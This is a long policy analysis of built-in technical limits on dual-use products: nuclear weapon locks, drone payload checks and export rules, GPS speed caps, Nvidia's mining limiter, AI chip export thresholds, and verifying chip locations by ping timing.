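Wiesner thought that existing safeguards already met the first aim at least in part, and that the new locks would give "probably decisive protection" against such a person. He also expected them to deter troops from unauthorised use. But he told Kennedy that no available device could fully achieve the fourth aim, which would require further development so that a weapon would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. Kennedy still chose the widest of five programmes, which covered both American and allied forces. Wiesner estimated that it would cost about $23 million and that installation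 would be complete by August 1964.

A code is an unusually good proxy here because the United States defines legitimate use by presidential authorisation. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official handbook, states that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never at any other time. Insiders call this the "always/never rule". Use without the president's order is illegitimate whatever the reason, so the lock doesn't have to detect the intentions of the people holding the weapon. No such rule exists for a camera drone, whose owner needs nobody's permission to inspect a roof and could use the same drone to drop a grenade.

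The lock can also hinder authorised use. Wiesner was satisfied that it would not make the weapons themselves less reliable, but a weapon would be useless if its code never arrived. Headquarters could guard against this by giving the code to the American custodian in the field, but the weapon would then be no more tightly controlled than it was before the lock was fitted, though just as ready for use.

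Modern weapons have more protection against seizure. According to the Department of Defense, some types can disable themselves if they detect an attempt to reach their critical components. The department also uses guards and requires at least two approved people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. These measures would be too expensive for most commercial products.

### Do civilian drones check their payloads?

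At least one drone maker checks payloads. DJI tells developers that any third-party payload connected to its Matrice 4E and 4T drones, or to later models, must contain an authentication chip. Several older models, including the Matrice 300 and 350, do not require one. DJI sells the chips cheaply, at 560 Hong Kong dollars for a box of 50, or about 11 each.

DJI also screens developers. According to its *How to Become a Payload SDK Developer*, applicants must submit a proposal for the payload they want to build, and DJI accepts only organisations with a registered legal name. The proposal gives DJI a chance to ask what the payload is for, which a chip can't do. The registration rule also excludes individuals whose projects are harmless.

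DJI describes the chip as a security measure that protects accessories' data from leaks and attacks, not as a defence against weapons. It affects makers of accessories that exchange data with the drone, such as gas detectors or loudspeakers, but doesn't affect a load that has no data connection to the aircraft.

DJI tries to keep weapons off its drones mostly through commitments from its sellers. It says that its distributors and resellers certify that they will neither sell drones to customers who clearly plan to use them in combat nor help modify drones for combat. It threatens to stop doing business with any that break this commitment, and it refuses to customise drones for combat or service those it identifies as used in combat. Another Chinese maker, iFlight, has told its distributors not to sell to customers in conflict zones or to those who may modify its drones, but concedes that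 it has no influence over how a drone is used after sale.

These promises bind the people who sell drones, but not a buyer who conceals a plan to misuse one or forms such a plan a year later. When Human Rights Watch raised the use of DJI's drones in Sudan, DJI replied that it had no authorised resellers there. That may be true, but its drones also kept reaching Ukraine and Russia after it stopped selling in those countries.

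Recent assessments describe conversion as easy and increasingly common. *The ungoverned sky*, a 2026 policy brief from Australia's Lowy Institute, reports that violent plots involving drones rose sharply over five years. Hamas used more than 100 modified commercial drones in its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. American authorities foiled two extremist plots involving explosive drones in 2024, and police in Belgium and Australia intervened in others in late 2025. According to the brief, domestic extremists' attempts have so far fallen short but are likely to continue.

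Lowy's proposals for safer design focus on geofencing and remote identification and do not include payload checks. The brief also suggests a shared database of prohibited designs for 3D-printed drone parts, which file-sharing sites and printer makers could use to block those designs. The database would target the added part instead of the aircraft. The brief recommends keeping the list narrow because hobbyists and businesses print many drone parts for ordinary reasons.

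### How export law classifies drones

Governments can't inspect what a drone will carry after export, so they classify drones by design features that suggest military value, then add conditions about the buyer and the intended use.

The American rules use flight time as one of their main measures. Longer flights make a drone more useful for military surveillance, but also for civilian work such as inspecting pipelines. Until January 2026, exporters needed a licence for most countries if a drone could fly out of the operator's sight for at least an hour. The threshold was 30 minutes if the drone could also handle gusts of 46 km/h.

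The interim rule of January 2026, published in the Federal Register, relaxed these controls because consumers could now cheaply buy abilities that had once given armies an advantage. The final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) went much further in August:

| Maximum flight time | Before 2026 | From January 2026 | From August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes to 1 hour, able to fly in strong gusts | Licence for most countries | No licence for most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group | No licence for most countries |
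| 1 to 3 hours | Licence for most countries | Licence for most countries | No licence for most countries |
| 3 hours or more | Licence for most countries | Licence for most countries | Licence for most countries |

A drone can still need a licence for other reasons. Missile controls apply to drones with a range of at least 300 km, and to those that can spray more than 20 litres of liquid. The second limit covers many crop sprayers because it applies whether the tank holds fertiliser or poison. The January rule made it easier to export long-range cargo drones and sprayers to close allies, as long as the drones could not carry 500 kg for 300 km.

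The August rule also kept controls on short-flight drones with certain lasers, thermal cameras or navigation systems. According to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026), officials feared that adversaries would buy inexpensive drones just to detach this equipment, which is more sensitive than the aircraft itself.

For the drones it released, the August rule relies more on who the buyer is. According to a client alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini (WSGR), sellers must take extra care to rule out military users and uses in China, Venezuela and four other countries. These checks now also cover some short-flight drones that had faced few controls. A drone also needs review as a possible military item if it has even one feature that its maker added for a military customer and that civilian versions lack.

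German law has a similar test, but officials apply it differently. The law can classify drones as dual-use goods, military goods or weapons of war, and the choice between the first two is supposed to depend only on technical design. In practice, the export office often infers a product's intended purpose from its first use, according to *From a recreational item to military goods*, an article by the law firm CMS. A maker whose first customer is an army could therefore face stricter rules than one who sells a similar drone to farmers. First use is some evidence of purpose but weak evidence about later buyers.

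In late 2025, Germany's economy ministry issued guidance on weapons of war that covers drones built to carry and fire weapons, and loitering munitions, which can search for a target before attacking it. The EU also requires a licence to export some goods that are not on its control list, including drones, if the exporter knows, or ought to know, that they are intended for military use in a country under embargo.

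China's rules matter most for small drones, because the market leader, DJI, is Chinese. Fortune reported that from 1 September 2024, China banned exports of civilian drones not on its control list for military or terrorist purposes. It also added infrared cameras, target-marking lasers and precise motion sensors to the list. Much the same equipment worried American officials two years later. At the same time, China lifted some temporary restrictions on civilian drones.

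An end-use ban of this kind depends on what the exporter can find out about how the drones will be used. A factory that receives an order from a defence ministry has a fair idea of their purpose, but a wholesaler supplying camera shops abroad may not know what the final buyers will do with them.

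## Capping performance: navigation receivers and graphics processors

Export officials use a drone's maximum flight time to decide whether its seller needs a licence. Manufacturers can also build a limit into a product, so that the product slows down or stops working beyond it. The designer looks for a measurable quantity that is high in the unwanted use and low in the intended ones, and sets the limit between the two. For satellite-navigation receivers, the gap is wide and the limit affects almost no one. Nvidia, the largest maker of graphics processors, found no such gap between gaming and cryptocurrency mining, so it tried to recognise mining directly. For AI chips, the unwanted and intended uses both require as much speed as possible.

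### Receivers that stop at missile speed

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position, including altitude, from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites, and its speed from small shifts in the signals' frequency. It already needs these figures for navigation, so to enforce a limit, the software only has to compare speed and altitude with a maximum and withhold the result if they are too high.

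The older limits on navigation receivers date from the Cold War and are still named after CoCom, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their export controls until 1994. They are usually given as a speed of 1,000 knots (about 514 metres per second) and an altitude of 18,000 metres. According to *COCOM GPS Tracking Limits*, a page by the tracking-equipment maker Raveon, one receiver from the American company Trimble stops giving navigation results if it exceeds either limit, then keeps resetting until it is back within both.

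The current US control uses a different speed threshold and has no altitude threshold. According to *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment* (Kim, 2022), a presentation by an official at the US Office of Space Commerce, it applies to aircraft receivers that can navigate at speeds above 600 metres per second. Companies can still sell these receivers abroad if they get a licence. Kim traces the control to the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting countries to slow the spread of missiles. Most commercial GPS receivers fall into a separate category with much lighter controls. Raveon's claim that the Commerce Department requires performance limits in all exportable GPS products therefore overstates the current rules.

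Speed is a good proxy here because a long-range ballistic missile has to be fast. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's curvature, an object launched at speed *v* and at the best angle lands *v*²/*g* away, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. At 600 metres per second, that is about 37 km. The missile regime is most concerned with ranges of 300 km or more, which require about 1,700 metres per second by the same formula, nearly three times the limit. Such a missile would also climb to about 75 km. An airliner cruises at roughly 250 metres per second at an altitude of about 12,000 metres, and cars and ships are far slower. No passenger aircraft has come near 600 metres per second since Concorde retired in 2003.

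However, many cruise missiles fly no faster than an airliner, and attack drones are often slower still, so speed alone cannot distinguish them from civilian aircraft. The American rules cover some of these weapons by also restricting receivers based on their design. A receiver designed for a missile needs a licence whatever its top speed, according to Kim's list of controls, and so do some airborne receivers with military decryption or protection against jamming.

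The older limits most affect people who fly equipment high for harmless reasons. A hobbyist's or school's weather balloon can reach 30,000 metres while rising at only about 5 metres per second. With the Trimble receiver, it would have no position above 18,000 metres, which is the last 40 minutes of the climb. The receiver should recover on the way down, which helps the owner find the equipment, but the track would be missing its highest part, which is often the purpose of the flight. Some manufacturers interpret the older limits as applying only when speed and altitude are both too high, so their receivers keep working on balloons, which never fly that fast. The 600-metre rule doesn't affect balloons either.

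Builders of amateur rockets and small satellites have a harder time because their craft move like missiles. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7,600 metres per second. When speed can't separate the uses, the American government considers who the buyer is. The law puts receivers for spacecraft in their own category, and a standing exception lets companies export them to 37 allied countries without individual licences.

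There is no public count of the missiles these limits have hindered. A state with its own electronics industry can make receivers without them, so the limits probably matter most to groups that depend on parts sold in shops. But they inconvenience almost no one else, so they don't need to stop many missiles to be worthwhile. SpaceX also uses speed as a proxy when it caps fast-moving Starlink internet terminals, although it enforces that cap from its own network.

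### A graphics card that slowed down for Ethereum

In early 2021, gamers were competing with cryptocurrency miners for new graphics cards. At the time, miners of Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency, competed for rewards by running the same calculation on one input after another until a result met a target. Graphics cards were good at this, so miners bought them in bulk.

Nvidia responded with Lite Hash Rate (LHR), a limiter introduced that February with the GeForce RTX 3060 card. The company said the card's driver, the software through which a computer controls the card, would look for specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut mining speed by about half, without affecting games. Nvidia also described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's built-in firmware, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*.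 The handshake was intended to stop anyone from removing the limiter by altering the driver alone.

Without the limiter, an RTX 3060 could make about 50 million guesses a second (50 MH/s, or megahashes per second), so Nvidia was aiming for about 25. At half speed, a card takes at least twice as long to earn back its price. Nvidia said the purpose was to get "more GeForce cards at better prices into the hands of gamers". It also had a commercial interest, because it announced a separate line of cards for miners the same day.

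The limiter lasted less than three weeks before Nvidia itself undid it. In March 2021 the company released a developer driver containing leftover internal test code that switched off the limiter on the RTX 3060 in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but anyone who had already downloaded it could keep and share it.

Nvidia later put LHR into new batches of its more powerful cards, and programmers worked on removing it. One mining program restored about 70% of full speed. In May 2022 another restored 100% on at least one model, the RTX 3080 Ti, as PC Gamer reported in *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. That card's speed rose from between 85 and 88 MH/s to 117 MH/s. Owners of other cards had mixed results, and criminals spread malware disguised as unlocking tools.

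The contest ended on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system that does not need mining. About a month later, Nvidia released a driver without the limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) describes a test of the old and new drivers on Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with almost the same algorithm. An RTX 3080 Ti sped up from 75 to 103 MH/s with the new driver. The old driver had therefore limited the card to about 73% of its full speed, well above the 50% Nvidia intended, perhaps because the mining software was already getting around part of the limit.

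The limiter could fairly be called "mostly meaningless" in October 2022, but it had some effect before then. The full unlock arrived more than a year after the launch and only four months before Ethereum mining ended. Until then, many miners with the newer cards had to accept less than full speed. A restriction that only delays people can still be useful if the activity it restricts is about to end. It is much less clear whether gamers got more cards, because a chip shortage and the changing price of Ethereum affected supply and demand at the same time.

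### Why mining was harder to detect than speed

Nvidia could have limited mining by slowing its cards' memory, but games need fast memory too, so it tried to identify the mining calculation instead. Each guess in Ethereum's mining contest took 64 readings of 128 bytes, or about 8 kilobytes in all, from a file of several gigabytes. Fifty million guesses a second therefore meant reading about 410 gigabytes a second, which is roughly as fast as an RTX 3060's memory can go. Slower memory would have slowed mining in proportion.

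Games and mining programs, like the spreadsheet and the game in Doctorow's argument, use many of the same basic instructions. The limiter therefore had to use patterns in those instructions to infer what the owner was trying to compute, whereas a navigation receiver only has to measure its own speed.

Such inferences also have a theoretical limit. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, which function it computes. LHR was still feasible because Nvidia only had to recognise one popular algorithm most of the time. But a detector has to rely on a program's outward features, which a programmer can often change without affecting the results. A missile builder cannot evade a receiver's speed limit in the same way, because a missile slow enough to stay under the limit will land short of its target.

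LHR also missed a good deal of mining that it was not designed to detect. Several other cryptocurrencies could be mined at full speed because their algorithms did not resemble Ethereum's closely enough. Nvidia could have checked for a broader pattern, such as heavy and steady use of memory, but some scientific programs use memory the same way, and the limit would have slowed them for users who had paid for a fast card.

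Finally, miners had a strong incentive to defeat the limiter, since every day at reduced speed cost them money. As with the floppy disks, only one expert had to succeed for all of them to benefit.

### AI chips built to fit under the threshold

From October 2022, the American government restricted sales of the fastest AI chips to China, whatever the buyer wanted them for. It did not try to make the chips detect what they were computing. The same multiplications can train a model for an online shop or for an army, so a cap on speed affects both.

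The main measure, now called total processing performance, is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. It handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, which gives the same score.

The first rules covered chips that reached 4,800 on an equivalent measure and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. A chip had to meet both conditions, so Nvidia could comply by lowering either figure. It reduced the speed of the links on its A100 and H100 and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. After the government closed this option, Nvidia designed the H20, which has fast links but much less processing power. The approximate specifications show what changed:

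| Chip | Total processing performance | Link to other chips (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |

A single H800 could do most AI calculations as fast as an H100. The slower links mattered when thousands of chips trained a model together, because the chips then have to exchange results constantly and may sit idle while they wait. Good engineering can reduce the waiting. The cap therefore made training harder but did not prevent it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and the model performed about as well as leading American ones of the time.

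In October 2023 the government dropped the condition about links and based its thresholds on processing performance and performance per unit of chip area, which brought the A800 and H800 under the export controls. The relevant performance threshold for a chip of the H20's density was 2,400, and the H20 scored 2,368.

The H20's low score exaggerates its weakness, because processing performance matters more for training a model than for running one. To produce each word or fragment of a word, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes and the chip serves one user, an H100 can read them at most 48 times a second and an H20 at most 57, so the H20 is slightly faster. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because one reading of the weights can then serve all of them and calculation becomes the bottleneck.

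The US government halted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). When the halt began, Nvidia told investors that the new licence requirement also covered other chips with the H20's memory speed or link speed. Officials had evidently noticed that the processing score did not account for these speeds.

A buyer can also make up for slow chips by using more of them. About seven H20s have the processing power of one H100, although they use more space and electricity and need more wiring. Navigation receivers can't be combined this way, because ten that stop working at 600 metres per second are no more use on a fast missile than one. A cap on each AI chip therefore raises the cost of a large computing project but doesn't limit its size, unless the government also limits the number of chips.

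### The H200 and sales to China in 2026

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, write that the H20 is about one-sixth as powerful as the H200. The change therefore greatly raised the performance limit for Chinese buyers, though they still could not buy the newer Blackwell chips.

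The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Officials previously presumed they would refuse a licence for such chips, but now they judge each application individually. The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, including AMD's competing MI325X, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. It does not cover chips already abroad, and Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that officials still presume refusal for requests to re-export the same chips to China from another country.

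The licences have conditions that the chips cannot enforce. Sellers must certify that the exports will not delay American orders, and total shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users. Buyers must screen their customers, and sellers must identify who will use the chips, including over a network. Each product must also be tested in a laboratory in the United States, which allows the government to collect a 25% import tariff.

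Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can verify compliance with the conditions on use once the chips are in China, where buyers can move them or hide behind shell companies and civilian and military work often overlap. They also point out that Washington has not settled whether it wants to cap China's abilities, slow their growth or merely influence how they develop, which makes it hard to choose the right threshold. A threshold of 21,000 would be far too high to stop China from training advanced models, but it might be too low to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips.

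The number of chips that reached China has also depended on Beijing. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that H200 exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deliveries under China's import licences began in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese companies had American permission for up to 100,000 chips each but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

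Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them, but did not say why or whether sales would resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

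Two days after Kress spoke, a US House committee published the licensing records. The Commerce Department had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that sellers had asked to export, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries accounted for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. Both companies are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although some approved buyers were added to the list after they got their licences. By late November 2026, the United States was allowing sales that China was holding back, and Nvidia had no plans for more sales.

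Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, which a limit on exports to China does not prevent. A rule that took effect on 19 November addresses this with a threshold for whole data centres. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a total processing performance of more than 12,000,000, equivalent to about 760 H200s, to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit also applies to the combined total of data centres that work together over a network.

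The new threshold accounts for slow chips adding up, but it is no better at identifying purpose. A Chinese retailer that rents 1,000 H200s to answer customers' questions exceeds the limit, while a military contractor that rents 500 may not. The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because officials fear the chips will be diverted from those countries. Some lawmakers want chips to report their location to address this.

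## Tying export-controlled machines and chips to a declared place

An export licence usually covers one buyer at one site, but the seller often knows little about what happens to the goods after delivery. To address this, some machine-tool makers have built in a device that locks a machine after someone moves it. Lawmakers in Washington want a milder measure for AI chips, called location verification, which lets a supplier or regulator check that equipment is where its owner declared it to be. A diverted chip would keep working, but the authorities would be more likely to notice the diversion.

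### Machine tools that lock after a move

Computer-controlled machine tools cut metal by following a program. The most capable move the tool and the workpiece along five axes at once, so they can shape the curved surfaces of hip implants, turbine blades and missile parts. Governments have restricted exports of such machines since the Cold War. Japan tightened its controls after it emerged in 1987 that the Japanese company Toshiba Machine had illegally sold the Soviet Union machines for milling submarine propellers.

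Relocation detection uses a motion sensor that keeps working when the machine's main power is off, because machine tools are unplugged before they are moved. If the sensor detects a move, the controller blocks the machine from restarting. The owner must then tell the maker where the machine is and who is using it. The maker checks the answers and, if the new site is acceptable, issues a code that unlocks the machine.

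The sensor detects movement but not location, so it may not distinguish a move across the workshop from a move to another country. The maker's staff have to do that, much as DJI's staff had to read applications to fly in Restricted Zones. This is more manageable for machine tools because a large one weighs several tonnes and may stay in the same spot for years. Owners who rearrange a factory or buy a second-hand machine still lose working time while they wait for a code, and they depend on the maker still being in business and willing to help.

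The best-known adopters are Japanese. Mori Seiki fitted the device to its machines and continued to after it and its German partner, Gildemeister, both took the name DMG Mori in 2013. Mazak, one of the world's largest machine-tool makers, and Citizen, which makes small precision lathes as well as watches, have also adopted versions of it.

### Western machines in Russian arms plants

Ukrainian intelligence has counted 1,400 Western machine tools at 160 Russian arms plants. The count is evidence that export controls on machine tools failed badly, but it is much weaker evidence about how well relocation detection works.

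About 80% of the machines, or roughly 1,120, arrived before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. If a factory bought a machine directly and never moved it, the sensor had no movement to detect. The factory might have switched from civilian parts to weapons, and the machine would have run the same way before and after.

The other 280 or so are more troubling, because they arrived after Western governments had greatly tightened their sanctions. But the count covers many manufacturers, and it does not show which machines had the device, which were moved after installation, or whether any of them locked. It also leaves out any machines that smugglers decided not to buy because of the lock. A fair test would need figures on how many machines locked after a move and how many of those ran again without the maker's help, which no maker appears to have published.

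In response to reports of its machines in Russian arms plants, DMG Mori says it stopped deliveries and service to Russia after the invasion. That is a reasonable answer about new sales, and machines without service or spare parts will eventually wear out. But the company can't use relocation detection to stop machines that were already there and stay where they are.

### Timing a chip's reply

AI chips are much easier to divert than machine tools. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, about half the number that the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese companies by November 2026. The estimate is very uncertain because it has to allow for undetected smuggling. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which give only a minimum for the total.

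A motion sensor would not suit AI chips, which a courier can carry. Most are made outside the United States, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before anyone switches it on. Satellite navigation is not much better, because the signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and a smuggler could fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

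The leading alternative is ping-based location verification, which times how long a chip takes to answer a message. The operator sets up landmark servers in known places. A landmark sends the chip a number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered. Because the number is unpredictable, nobody can prepare the answer before the message arrives.

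The landmark also records how long the exchange took. If the signal travels at speed *v* and the round trip takes time *t*, the signal can have covered a total distance of at most *v* × *t*. Half of that was the outward journey, so:

distance ≤ *v* × *t* ÷ 2

Suppose the reply takes 20 milliseconds, or 0.02 seconds. Light travels at about 300,000 km per second, so it could cover 6,000 km in that time, and the chip is at most 3,000 km away. In optical fibre, light travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the maximum to about 2,000 km. Shorter replies give tighter limits:

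| Reply time (milliseconds) | Maximum distance at light speed (km) | Maximum distance in fibre (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 100 |
| 5 | 750 | 500 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 7,500 | 5,000 |

The light-speed figures hold whatever equipment the owner has. The fibre figures assume that the signal travelled entirely through ordinary fibre, which is usually true on the internet, but a radio link could make it false. The chip is normally closer than either figure because cables take detours and the equipment along the way adds delays. The time the chip takes to produce its signature also adds to the calculated distance, by 100 km per millisecond in fibre.

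If a chip's owner has declared that it is in Singapore, a 20-millisecond reply to a landmark there does not quite rule out China, even assuming that signals travel no faster than light in fibre, because the Chinese island of Hainan is just under 2,000 km away. A 5-millisecond reply easily rules out China, although the chip could still be in Malaysia or parts of Indonesia. Regulators who only want to know that a chip is not in China therefore need fairly few landmarks, as long as some are close to where chips are supposed to be.

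An owner can easily delay a chip's reply, but a delay makes the chip seem further away. To make it seem nearer, the owner would have to get the reply back sooner, and the signal cannot travel faster than light. If a smuggler moves a chip from Singapore to Beijing, about 4,500 km away, a query from Singapore and the chip's reply will together take at least 30 milliseconds.

Ordinary network delays also make chips look further away, so an honest owner with a slow connection may fail the test. The operator can prevent many of these false alarms by repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply, since one quick reply is enough to clear a chip. Repetition does not help a smuggler, because a distant chip will not reply quickly however many times it is tested. This differs from most of the checks described so far, such as Nvidia's mining limiter, where a more lenient rule lets through more unwanted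 uses.

All of this assumes that the reply comes from the chip in question. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key, which would compromise the check. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype identified chips it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy, but the tests were small-scale, and a real system would have to distinguish millions of chips.

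The check also works only if the chip is switched on and connected. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that the check reveals little while chips are in transit or storage, which is when many of them disappear. An operator could treat a chip as suspicious if it has not responded for a long time, but the chip may also be broken, its data centre may be unfinished, or its owner may keep sensitive work off the internet.

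### CSET's assessment

The most thorough public assessment of ways to verify where chips are is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2026. They considered physical inspections, video inspections, mailing chips to an inspector, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation. They judged each method by whether a regulator can verify the result, how accurate it is, how secure it is against cheating, and whether it is practical to repeat.

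Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the other methods were not secure enough, and that some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. A video call, for example, shows an inspector only what the person holding the camera chooses to film.

To compare costs, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The result strongly favors pings, but it comes from a model, and nobody has yet run either method at that scale. The researchers still want inspectors to follow up suspicious pings, because a late reply doesn't prove that a chip has been diverted.

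Cost estimates have become less optimistic. In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that setting up a software-only system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million, roughly the price of a few dozen high-end AI chips. CSET now calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Its preferred system includes physical inspections as well as software, which probably explains part of the difference.

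CSET expects pings to give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on avoiding detection. That might deter some smuggling, but Feldgoise says it is impossible to know exactly how much. The leads could help the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export rules and has very few staff for the number of companies involved. They would be less useful, though, if staff had no time to visit the suspicious chips.

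The researchers also think that the limits of location verification have received too little attention. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Even that requires a good connection and a nearby landmark server, since a signal in fibre travels 32 km and back in about a third of a millisecond. A 20-mile error hardly matters for telling Singapore from Beijing, but it matters much more if a licence covers only one of two neighbouring data centres or the declared site is close to the Chinese border. Well-resourced adversaries might also make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

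Because chips often change hands, CSET wants a single organisation to track where each chip should be and report any that are elsewhere. It would let companies choose their methods at first, provided they meet the four criteria, and let the bureau decide later whether to require a particular method. To limit conflicts of interest, it also wants an independent company, certified by the bureau, to run the landmark servers, because chipmakers and data-centre owners both lose business when someone finds a diverted chip.

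### The industry's objections

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed a bill to require location checks, describing them as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the checks were feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview with MIT Technology Review, quotes Foster describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

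Foster's account is second-hand evidence from a supporter of the bill. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked about it. But there was already some reason to believe him. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Dorsey (2026) reports that developers had demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls the underlying methods relatively mature, although some of the engineers it interviewed worried about cost, power use and security.

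On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its location-checking tool, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies that buy AI chips in bulk and rent them out. The tool is free, and Nvidia says it already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool uses server reports and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be.

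This makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, but Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia's announcement gave no start date, list of chips or penalty for neoclouds that decline. The tool relies on signed reports that Nvidia supports only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so older models such as the H100 may not be covered. The neoclouds also run the tool themselves and show the results to government auditors. This is much weaker than the independent operation that CSET recommends, because a neocloud hiding diverted chips would be helping to produce the evidence.

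Other objections concern the burden on honest customers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia. He said in an interview for *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He was talking mainly about the new licences for exports to Malaysia and four other countries, and was much more positive about the tracking tool. He said his company would adopt it if promising to use it would help customers get their chips approved. IAPS made a similar argument in 2024, suggesting that checks on individual chips could reduce the need to restrict whole countries, but companies in Malaysia have so far been given both the tracking tool and the new licences.

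Foreign buyers may also distrust chips that can reveal their location to an American company. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, discusses whether embedded controls would preserve or erode trust in American technology. By then, Chinese regulators had already summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, according to a report quoted in Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. Nvidia denied building in any such functions. Beijing has its own reasons to steer companies towards Chinese chips, so its complaint is weak evidence of how buyers in other countries would react.

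The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, replies that data-centre operators already record every chip's temperature and power use. A ping reveals an approximate region and nothing about the models or data on the chip. This is a good answer to privacy concerns, but it is less reassuring to a foreign government that fears the next software update will do more than locate the chip.

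### The Chip Security Act

The bill that the industry association opposed is the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Its main provisions were:

- Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism has to help show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.
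- Within the same year, the department must make a rule requiring reports when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place, or when there is evidence of tampering.
- The department must assess stronger mechanisms within two years, and may require them up to two years after that.
- The department may keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip.

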